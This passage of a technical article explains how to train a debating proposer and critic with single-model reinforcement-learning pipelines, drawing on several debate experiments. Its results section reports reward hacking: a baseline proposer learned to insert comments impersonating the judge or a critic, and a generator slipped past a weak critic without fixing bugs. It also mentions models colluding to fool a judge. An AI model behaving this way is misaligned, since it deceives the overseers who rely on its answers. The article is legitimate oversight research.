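# Training two debaters on reinforcement learning systems built for one model

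## What debate training needs and what a standard pipeline provides

Debate training is a proposed way to teach an AI system to give true and useful answers to questions that its human supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI players argue about an answer, a judge picks a winner, and a learning algorithm adjusts the players so that they win more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that the judge would see a flaw too subtle to find alone once a capable opponent pointed it out.

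Reinforcement learning software for language models was designed for a simpler task than debate. One model answers a prompt, a program or another model scores the answer, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the first model. Adapting this software to a two-player game means changing it in several places, and finding those places requires some knowledge of the ordinary training loop.

### The loop for a single model

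A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error, making responses that score well more probable and those that score badly less probable.

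*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides reinforcement learning into a generation stage and a training stage. During generation, many graphics processors run the current policy on a batch of prompts and collect rollouts, which are complete sampled episodes from prompt to reward. During training, the system turns the rollouts into a learning signal and updates the weights, the numbers that define the model. It then sends the new weights back to the generating processors, and the cycle repeats. Generation can take around 80% of the total time because the model must generate tokens one at a time.

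The reward can come from human preference labels (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), preferences from an AI judge (RLAIF), or a program that checks the answer against a known solution (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that these methods appeared in that order.

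A raw reward carries little information by itself. A score of 0.6 is good on a question where the model usually gets 0.2 and poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, and the difference is the response's advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline, typically one about as large as the policy itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, got rid of that network. They sampled a group of responses to the same question and used the group's average reward as the baseline, a method they named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In its simplest form, the advantage of response *i* in a group of *G* responses is its reward minus the group's mean:

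A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

Suppose a model writes four responses to a mathematics problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the correct response an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If three of the four were right, each correct response would get +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. In both cases, the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

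Shao and colleagues also divided the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Many later implementations leave the division out. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason. A group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 contains real differences in quality, while a group with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 has hardly any. After division by the standard deviation, the best response in either group has an advantage of about 1.22. If only the mean is subtracted, the advantages are 0.5 and 0.05. Division does less harm when rewards are pass or fail. Even then, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, very easy and very hard questions can have little spread in their rewards, and dividing by a small number can make the updates unstable.

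The last step is to update the weights. When only the finished response has a score, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, even if some lines are better than others. For each token, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction that raises the token's log-probability, multiplied by the advantage, so a negative advantage reverses the direction. Limits on the size of the change keep one batch from moving the policy too far. The loop uses a lot of text. In the DeepSeekMath experiment, it sampled 64 responses for each question.

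### The 2018 proposal

This loop depends on the reward. A program can check the answer to a competition problem, but it can't easily check whether code is maintainable or a research plan is sensible. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from a Google DeepMind safety team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply more and more of the reward for such tasks. They point out that convincing a judge is often easier than doing the task correctly.

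Irving and colleagues had approached the same problem from the perspective of human supervision. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can recognise success at others that they could not perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. For tasks where a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is any good, Irving and colleagues wanted a second AI to point out the flaws. An alleged flaw may itself be false, so the first AI can reply, and the exchange continues until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

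In the debate game, both players see a question and each states an answer. Neither has to defend an assigned side, and their answers may agree. The players then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, and decides who wins. The reward is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

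"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice goes first and proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments, without listing all the merits of the two places. Each player chooses the branch that most weakens the opponent's case, and the judge only has to rule on the point where the line ends.

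This works only if, as "AI Safety via Debate" puts it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this claim as empirical, so it may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, according to the paper, both players should tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for a computer, shows what the opponent adds. Let H stand for the judge, treated as a fast algorithm that accepts or rejects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one model looks for a response *x* to question *q* that the judge accepts:

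there exists x such that H(q, x) = 1

With a critic in the game, the response has to survive every possible objection *y*:

there exists x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". A judge who only checks single answers can handle NP, the class of problems where a fast algorithm can verify a proposed solution. If the debaters play perfectly and have enough turns, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that contains NP as well as perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because they do not expect real debaters to play perfectly.

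"AI Safety via Debate" proposed debate as a training procedure. The players would learn by self-play, in which the same model, or copies of it, plays every side, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had done in Go. The paper suggested giving both players the same weights to keep them evenly matched, because a much stronger player could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. People would be too slow and expensive to judge every game, so a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most of them. This model could be weaker than the players if, as the paper assumed, judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

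The experiment in "AI safety via debate" tested little of this, because only the judge was trained, and that was done beforehand. The judge was a small neural network that could see only a few pixels of a picture of a handwritten digit. An honest player and a lying player took turns revealing pixels, and they picked their moves by searching through possible games. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, and the liar committed in advance to one false digit, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The result supports the idea that competition can bring out the truth for a weak judge, but it is not evidence that two learning debaters improve together. The paper describes how training could fail if both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a player that starts lying again.

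Most of the recent training experiments use a less symmetrical game, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it. Some papers keep the names Alice and Bob for these roles. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, describes training one policy in both roles. The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of the judge's votes it wins, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

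### Debate in training and debate at answer time

"Debate" can also mean having models argue over a question when someone asks it, to get a better verdict or answer to that question without changing the models' weights. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this kind of debate on programming and logic puzzles. They compared a judge that heard a proposer and a critic with a judge that heard only one side. Hearing both raised macro-F1, a measure of how well the judge sorts right answers from wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairings of models and tasks, and made no difference on the other two. They explicitly left the value of debate during training out of their study.

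In debate training, the argument exists to produce a reward. Once training ends, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response. Irving and colleagues had already noted that the players can stop after stating their answers once they are trained. A user of the finished model therefore never sees the critic's output or waits for a debate.

Debate training succeeds if the proposer, answering alone, has become more accurate or more honest, whereas debate at answer time succeeds if the judge is right more often. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore conclude that the critic may even lie, as long as the pressure it exerts leads to correct and well-behaved first answers.

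One project can combine the two practices. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a single model both to reason alone and to weigh conflicting answers, so that it performs better in debates held at answer time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with debate first, while the models are still unlikely to collude, and afterwards running an occasional full debate as a safety check to catch bad behaviour. They suggest this order because models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

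Running a debate at answer time requires a script that passes messages between finished models. Debate training has to use the verdict to update the debaters' weights, which requires going through the reinforcement learning pipeline.

### Six assumptions in the standard pipeline

Several open-source frameworks supply this pipeline. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three of them, verl, OpenRLHF and slime, and reports that such frameworks are widely used in research and industry. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the mainstream frameworks of the time mainly supported one policy with one store of training data and one pool of hardware. The usual case now takes little code. In the documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a popular open-source library, the user names a model, a reward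 function and a set of mathematics problems in about a dozen lines, and starts a run that takes roughly a day on eight processors.

A script can be that short because the pipeline takes a good deal for granted.

1. One set of weights learns. A debate has two players with opposed goals, so someone must decide whether one set of weights plays both roles or two sets train side by side.

2. Each prompt leads to one response, and the score belongs to that response. As Zhao and colleagues explain, comparison within a group is fair only if every response answers an identical prompt. A debate puts several turns by two players under a single verdict, and critiques of different proposals start from different prompts.

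3. The reward is cheap. In Hugging Face's example a small function compares the model's final answer with the known one, whereas the judge in a debate is usually a language model that has to read the transcript, and Kenton and colleagues sampled theirs eight times per rollout.

4. The environment stays the same while the model learns. A mathematics problem has the same answer on the last day of training as on the first, but a debater's environment includes an opponent that changes with every update. Irving and colleagues listed this among the attractions of debate, because each player's progress sets the other a harder task.

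5. A rising average reward shows progress. With rewards of *r* and 1 − *r*, and leaving any penalties aside, the average over the two players is one half at every step, whatever they have learned; each player's own average can also stand still while both improve.

6. Training resembles use. A model that practises answering questions will later answer questions, while a debate-trained model also practises attacking answers, and in longer games defending them, before a judge that its eventual users will never see.

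Some of these assumptions have loosened since 2025, mainly because developers wanted to train agents, which are models that use tools and act over many turns. *AgentRL* (2025) presented a framework for multi-turn training on many kinds of task, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) compared a group of open-source agent frameworks released that year. But *Agent Lightning* (2025) reported that the large training systems still focused on single-turn work, and that developers generally had to rebuild an existing agent inside the training system before they could train it.

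The standard tools have since added some of what debate training needs. Hugging Face's guide *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* shows the same trainer teaching a model to play Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word in six attempts. The model guesses, reads the feedback and guesses again, and receives a reward of 1 at the end if it wins. One rollout can thus contain many turns, along with text that the model did not write. However, the script still specifies only one model, and the Wordle program does not learn during training as a second debater would.

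Tools for training several models together have also appeared. Zhao and colleagues built a system that gives each policy its own pool of processors and sends each role's data to the right weights, and *Dr. MAS* (2026) names two frameworks, MARTI and PettingLLMs, that offer a practical interface for multi-agent training. The agents in this line of work mostly cooperate, whereas a proposer and a critic have no common reward. In Zhao and colleagues' programming task, for example, one agent writes code, another writes tests for it, and both share in a team reward when the code passes a trusted set of tests.

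## One model, two models or a frozen opponent

The verdict in a debate gives each player a reward, but the developer decides how many models learn from it. With shared weights, one model plays both proposer and critic under different prompts and learns from both roles. With separate weights, each role has its own model, which is updated separately. With a frozen critic, only the proposer learns, and its opponent stays the same throughout the run. The choice affects how much hardware a run needs and how much of the standard software has to change. It may also affect whether debate training works, because a proposer can learn the weaknesses of an opponent that never improves.

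### What each arrangement costs

Memory is the easiest requirement to estimate. Processors that train a model must hold its weights, the latest gradient (the direction of the next update) and the optimiser's running averages. In a common set-up these take about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 480 gigabytes for a policy with 30 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues point out that a second trainable model of the same size doubles this figure. A frozen critic only generates text, so it needs about 60 gigabytes for its weights, plus some working space. If the critic is a commercial model called over the internet, it takes up no local memory.

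Sharing weights saves memory, but every update then affects both roles. Kenton and colleagues, who used shared weights, warn that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. For example, an update that makes the critic quicker to allege errors also changes the model that writes the solutions. Practice at finding errors might also teach the model to avoid them. Kenton and colleagues measured neither effect. To keep the two-player game stable, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Debate therefore needed more steps than the single-player baseline to reach its best accuracy.

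Using one network for both the proposer and the critic also rules out a stationary opponent. Even if the developer discards all the critic's data, training the proposer changes the critic too. Keeping the critic fixed requires storing a separate copy of the network.

The standard software needs the least change when the critic is frozen, because the developer can put the critic inside the reward function. If *q* is the question, *x* the proposer's solution and *y* the frozen critic's reply to them, the reward is simply the judge's verdict J on all three:

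R(q, x) = J(q, x, y)

The trainer receives a prompt, a response and a score, as in a single-player run. With shared weights, the rollout code also has to build a second prompt containing the proposer's solution, record which role wrote each response and attach the right reward to it. Separate weights require all of this, plus two optimisers, two data stores and two transfers of new weights to the processors that generate responses. The developer also has to divide those processors between the models.

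It is also possible to train two models in turn, so that each stage is an ordinary run with one learner. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics in a stage of their own, on questions that come with answers other models have already written. The critic gives an answer too, and the main part of its advantage is

A = 2 (R − g)

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and g is the share of the earlier answers that were right. If a quarter of them were right, a correct critic gets +1.5 and a wrong one −0.5. If all of them were right, a correct critic gets nothing, so the reward favours critics that succeed where the other models fail. It also requires a known answer.

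*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) repeats the alternation over many rounds, for writing tasks that have no known answer. In each round, the critic learns while the writing model stays fixed, and then the writing model learns from revisions that the updated critic suggested. The paper's reason for retraining the critic each round is that advice useful to an early version of the writer may be redundant for a stronger one. However, this critic is a helper rather than an opponent, and it earns its reward when the revision improves.

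### How one debate becomes two training records

A trainer built for one policy can train both players in a two-player game if they share weights. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the clearest example, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic.

The task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Radhakrishnan cut the four options for each question to two and hid the passage from the judge. Each debater could read the passage and had to argue for the answer assigned to it, right or wrong. Debaters could quote the passage, and a program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the text. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. All the models started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2.

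Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because the models failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. Radhakrishnan hoped that good opening statements that anticipated obvious objections would keep much of the benefit. Training was also simpler because neither argument depended on the other.

For each question, the software built two prompts that differed in the assigned answer, and the same model wrote an argument for each. The judge then read both arguments. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The software took the judge's logits for the tokens "A" and "B" and calculated two rewards:

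r_A = logit(A) − logit(B)

r_B = logit(B) − logit(A)

The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the judge assigns an 80% probability to A being right and 20% to B, the ratio is 4, so A's reward is +1.39 and B's is −1.39. At 99% the rewards are +4.60 and −4.60, and at 50% both are zero. The game is zero-sum, and a player gains by making the judge more confident that it is right, even when it would have won anyway.

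The software then stored two separate PPO episodes for the one model. The first held the prompt for side A, the argument for A and r_A, and the second held the same items for side B. From there on the trainer handled them like any other pair of scored responses. If *a* and *b* are the two arguments, p_A and p_B their prompts, and π the policy, then without PPO's baseline and its limits on step size the two records together push the weights in the direction

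r_A × [∇ log π(a | p_A) − ∇ log π(b | p_B)]

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes an argument more probable. When A wins, r_A is positive, and the update makes A's argument more probable under A's prompt and B's less probable under B's. The records have to be separate. If the software had stored the debate as one long response with the sum of the two rewards, the total would always have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

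At first, each argument also received a score from a preference model, which rates the general quality of a response. Further experiments produced similar results without this score, so the reward from the game was enough. In a second version of the experiment, the judge also learned to predict the correct answer from the question and the two arguments, but this training was separate from the reinforcement learning.

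Training used 1,586 questions, with another 500 held out for testing. On the held-out questions, the judge was right 73.1% of the time at the start, 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the arguments carried information. Later versions of the debater also beat earlier ones more often.

These figures are weak evidence of whether training the debaters made verdicts more accurate. Each one averages over the same set of weaker and stronger debaters, and only the version of the judge changes, so the rise of 4.6 points measures what the judge learned. When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the strength of the debaters, there was no strong trend, and accuracy was much lower when one debater was much stronger than the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge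 Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the 2023 run as failing to show a significant increase in the judge's accuracy. The run did establish that a standard PPO trainer can run self-play debate, provided that each player speaks once and neither sees the other's argument.

### Shared weights in the 2026 Gemini experiment

Kenton and colleagues kept the shared weights but changed almost everything else. Their proposer has no assigned side and writes its own solution, which the critic reads before replying. The judge stays frozen. They measured whether the proposer's answers became more accurate, whereas the 2023 experiment measured the judge.

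The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, already trained on example responses. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and the researchers held back half of them for validation. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one, as the researchers intended.

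Each player could reason privately at any length before writing a response, and the opponent and the judge saw only the response. Critiques had a word limit to keep the game balanced. The judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Neither debate nor the single-player baseline used known answers to compute rewards. In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution without a critique. Another run used RLVR for comparison.

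The best accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% for the single-player baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for RLVR. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The difference between debate and the baseline grew after the peak, as the baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its proposer had learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of responses, and by 60% they appeared in almost all. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

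Kenton and colleagues have good reason to consider this stability more important than the two extra points. They could find the baseline's peak only because they had the answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would not know when to stop training and would probably end up with a model well below 72.6%.

The two-point difference rests on only three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and one RLVR run. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% also depends on the single RLVR run. The contrast between a baseline that declines and a debate run that holds steady is much larger and doesn't depend on the probability calculation.

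### Why Moonshot froze its sub-agents

Developers who train several agents on a common task have a strong incentive to let only one of them learn. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with its open-source model Kimi K2.5. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that learns to split a large task into parts and hand them to sub-agents that work in parallel. Kimi's announcement gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The sub-agents are frozen copies from fixed earlier points in training, and the trainer treats their output as information from the environment, like the result of a web search.

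The report gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents: unclear credit and unstable training. A single reward for the whole team could reinforce some sub-agents' mistakes when the final answer is right, and discourage good work by most of them when it is wrong. With the sub-agents frozen, the reward is used only to train the orchestrator to divide and assign the work.

Even so, the orchestrator needed more than a score for the final result. The reward has three parts:

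r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create many useless sub-agents, so the second term rewards subtasks that a sub-agent completes. The last term scores the result. Moonshot reduced the weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training. On tasks that required wide searches for information, the resulting system scored 79.0% on a measure of correct items found, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and worked up to 4.5 times faster.

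*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but neither company has disclosed whether it trains the agents to coordinate.

Freezing the sub-agents in Moonshot's system is safer than freezing an opponent in a debate would be, because an orchestrator has little to gain from a sub-agent's weaknesses. The sub-agent's failures usually lower the orchestrator's own reward. In a debate, a proposer gets more reward whenever the critic misses an error, so training against a frozen critic steadily favours the kinds of error that critic misses. The Kimi result shows that freezing all but one model can work at large scale when the models share a goal. The evidence conflicts on whether a frozen opponent is good enough.

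### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried debates with frozen critics, which they called through an API (an interface to a model running elsewhere). Debate did no better than the single-player baseline, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. But the paper reports this result in one sentence, without figures and together with a different experiment that allowed draws, so the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the frozen critics they tried were not enough.

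*RLAC* (2025) found a similar result in programming and offers an explanation. A generator writes a response, a critic proposes a test that the response may fail, and an external validator checks whether it does. The generator levelled off at 92.1% of problems solved on the first attempt with a static critic, but reached 93.3% with a critic that learned throughout. The static critic's tests had turned into minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator escaped detection by simplifying or shortening its output without fixing the bugs. The gain is only 1.2 points, though, and the task is easier than debate because the validator stops the critic from winning by fooling a judge.

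Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, came to a different result. This was the first study from the scalable oversight team at the research group Arcadia Alignment, and it did not train any models. In place of weight updates it used best-of-n selection, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was right after reading each critique. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom, best-of-n selects it with probability

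(k / 50)^n − ((k − 1) / 50)^n

Every solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, but the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance when n = 10. A larger n therefore imitates a proposer that has learned to win more often. Gould and colleagues selected critiques the same way, favouring those that most lowered the judge's estimate, to imitate a critic that had learned. This let them strengthen either player on its own, which is hard to do when the two share weights.

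The experiment used 28 questions from programming, logic puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the proposer less accurate on the programming questions, a sign of judge hacking. On average, adding an ordinary prompted critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy. Replacing that critic with a best-of-10 critic made almost no further difference in any of the three areas.

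The effect varied between questions. On five of ten programming questions, stronger selection of critiques did help, mostly because the selected critiques contained a numerical counterexample. In one case the proposer had guessed a formula for the expected length of a random walk on a tree. A weak critique contained no counterexample, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used a tree with two branches of one node each, where the formula gives 6, and put the true value at 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, so the test case did disprove the formula, but the critique's calculation was wrong. Selecting for winning arguments can therefore improve the verdict without making the arguments reliable.

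A third kind of evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues, who studied debate at answer time with an untrained critic and fixed answers from the proposer. On the three pairings of models where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. On one pairing where debate failed, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

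A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Its five pairings are too few to fully separate the critic's advantage over the judge from the general capability of the models. Either way, the result applies to answers from a proposer that is not adapting to the judge or the critic. A frozen critic that outperforms the judge at the start of training could lose its advantage once the proposer learns which errors the critic overlooks.

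The three set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Gould and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the proposer improves | Reinforcement learning | Selection among 50 solutions | No improvement |
| Fixed critic | Model called through an API | Prompted model, forbidden to concede | Prompted model, free to agree |
| Measure of success | Proposer's accuracy | Proposer's accuracy | Judge's labelling of answers |
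| Result with a fixed critic | No better than no critic | About as good as an optimised critic | Better labels on three of five pairings |

One difference is that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the critic than best-of-n does. Best-of-n can only choose among responses the model already produces, separately for each question. Reinforcement learning can turn a rare trick into a habit that carries over to every question, as happened when the baseline's proposer began to impersonate the judge in almost every response. A fixed critic may cope with the best of 50 ordinary solutions and still fail against a proposer that has been trained against it for thousands of updates. Gould and colleagues accept this, calling their result inconclusive and suggesting that a better critic may start to matter only when the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

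The studies also differ in how many critiques inform each score. For their unoptimised critic, Gould and colleagues averaged the judge's estimates over all 50 critiques of a solution. In the main design of Kenton and colleagues, each solution gets one critique. A follow-up comment on the Gould study separated the effect of averaging over many critiques, which helped a great deal, from the effect of selecting the most damaging ones, which helped very little except in programming debates that included a rebuttal. Much of the benefit that Gould and colleagues credit to a fixed critic may therefore come from averaging over 50 critiques, which would take a lot of compute to produce for every rollout in a training run.

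The critic's instructions may also matter. Gould and colleagues told their critic to attack the solution and never concede. In the Gemini experiment, the default prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. That critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward had overridden the prompt. Runs with a more adversarial prompt produced the same behaviour. Part of what a trained critic learns may be to keep attacking, and a developer can get some of that from a frozen model by changing the prompt.

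Kenton and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, with a frozen proposer and a critic that learned from known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So the critic could recognise errors, and its difficulty was persuading the judge. This makes it less likely that a trained critic is useful mainly because it gets better at mathematics.

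An experiment to settle the question would keep the Gemini study's task, judge, prompts and word limit and change only the critic. The first run would use a frozen copy of the starting model, and the second would use a frozen critic from the end of an earlier debate run. In the third, the developer would replace the frozen critic with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. In the fourth, the critic would have its own weights and learn continuously. Every run would need the same number of proposer updates at the same learning rate, because the runs with frozen critics can use the whole batch to train the proposer and would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

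If the starting copy did as well as the continuously learning critic, debate training would need little more than a new reward function. If the experienced copy did as well but the starting copy did not, a developer could train a critic once and reuse it. If neither frozen copy did as well but the regularly replaced one did, the critic would have to keep up with the proposer but would not need training of its own. A shared-weights run would show whether practice as a critic helps or harms the proposer. All the runs would have to continue well past the point where the single-player baseline starts to decline, because debate had its largest effect there. Each would also need several random seeds to detect a difference as small as two points.

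## Assigning credit to turns when only the verdict is scored

Credit assignment means working out which parts of an episode deserve credit or blame for the final reward. Suppose a proposer writes a correct solution, the critic alleges an error that does not exist, and the proposer's rebuttal is so muddled that the judge sides with the critic. The trainer receives only the verdict. If it applies that verdict to every turn, the update makes the correct solution less probable along with the muddled rebuttal, and makes the false allegation more probable.

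In a debate, the trainer has to assign credit to players, turns and tokens. The verdict already splits the score between players, giving the proposer *r* and the critic 1 − *r*, but a score that is good for a critic may be poor for a proposer. Assigning credit to turns is difficult when a player speaks more than once or when its expected score depends on what the other player wrote earlier. Within a turn, some tokens are part of the winning argument and others are padding, as in any single-player run.

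*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work published between January 2024 and July 2026 and finds 56 core methods for assigning credit in language models, of which only four concern several agents. Zhang also estimates that when every action in an episode shares one baseline, the noise in the total update rises in proportion to the number of turns, so a task of 100 turns has a signal-to-noise ratio per action roughly 100 times worse than a single response. Debates in training experiments have had between two and four speeches, so their length adds little noise, and most of the noise comes from the opponent.

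### A baseline for each role

Suppose proposers win 0.7 of the judge's votes on average and critics win 0.3. A trainer that pools both players' records will subtract a baseline of 0.5, so the average proposer turn gets an advantage of +0.2 and the average critic turn gets −0.2. A critique that wins 0.4 is better than the average critique but gets −0.1, while a solution that wins 0.6 is worse than the average solution but gets +0.1. Subtracting each role's own average instead gives the critique +0.1 and the solution −0.1.

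The pooled baseline adds noise to the updates but no bias. Pushing down every critique in proportion to how often the model writes it leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they must sum to one, so the constant −0.2 cancels out over a very large number of samples. But a real batch contains only a few critiques per question, and the update pushes down the ones the model happened to write.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, dealt with this by keeping a separate running average for each role. They trained one language model to play both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and a simple negotiation. The reward arrives only at the end of a game and is zero-sum. If R_p is the reward of player *p* in game *G*, the method, called role-conditioned advantage estimation, updates a baseline *b* and subtracts it:

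b_{G,p} ← α × b_{G,p} + (1 − α) × R_p

A_{G,p} = R_p − b_{G,p}

With α set to 0.95, each new result moves the baseline, a running average, 5% of the way toward that result. The algorithm updates the baseline before subtracting it, so every advantage is 5% smaller than it would otherwise be, which makes no practical difference. All of a player's turns in one game receive the same advantage.

When Liu and colleagues removed the role baselines, the model's reasoning traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it was writing little more than its next move. Its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, which it never saw in training, fell from 35% to 12%. With the role baselines, traces stayed between about 1,300 and 1,500 characters. The size of the updates also differed between the two runs. Without role baselines, it jumped erratically and then dropped close to zero, a sign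 that the model had settled into a degenerate habit. The paper puts the start of the collapse at 100 updates in one place and at 200 in another.

The run that collapsed had no baseline, and a pooled one would not have helped. The two players' rewards in a zero-sum game always average zero, so subtracting a pooled average is the same as subtracting nothing. The experiment therefore does compare a pooled baseline with one per role. The comparison also carries over to debate. With rewards of *r* and 1 − *r* and a pooled baseline of 0.5, the advantages are *r* − 0.5 and 0.5 − *r*, which are again equal and opposite. It is less clear why noisy updates should make a model stop reasoning, or whether the effect would be as large in a debate, where the rewards are graded and a language model decides the winner.

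Role baselines matter most when the roles have different expected returns. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters by self-play and normalised each role's results separately. One version learned the three-card poker game and then played a larger form of poker that it had not practised. Its normalised returns were 63.9 when moving first and 62.1 when moving second, compared with 35.7 and 21.5 for a version trained without separate normalisation. In a cooperative card game, where both players have similar returns, removing separate normalisation lowered the score only from 55.6 to 52.5. The pattern has exceptions. For example, the version trained on noughts and crosses did better at that game as first player without separate normalisation.

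Proposers and critics, like the poker players, probably need a separate baseline for each role, because their average rewards differ and the gap changes as each learns. The 2023 Anthropic experiment could do without role baselines because its two debaters had the same task and differed only in the answer assigned to them.

A trainer that works with groups, as GRPO does, can sample several complete debates on one question and use their mean rewards as baselines instead of a running average. It subtracts the mean proposer reward from each proposer's reward, and does the same separately for the critics. With 64 questions and eight debates on each, a batch contains 512 debates, 1,024 player records and 128 groups. The software change is small, since each record only needs a role label as well as a question label. The baseline also stays up to date, whereas a running average lags behind when one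 player improves quickly.

### Why the critic also needs the same solution

Grouping by question and role still leaves a difficulty for the critic. If r̄ is the proposers' mean reward on a question, the critic's advantage in debate *i* is

(1 − r_i) − (1 − r̄) = −(r_i − r̄)

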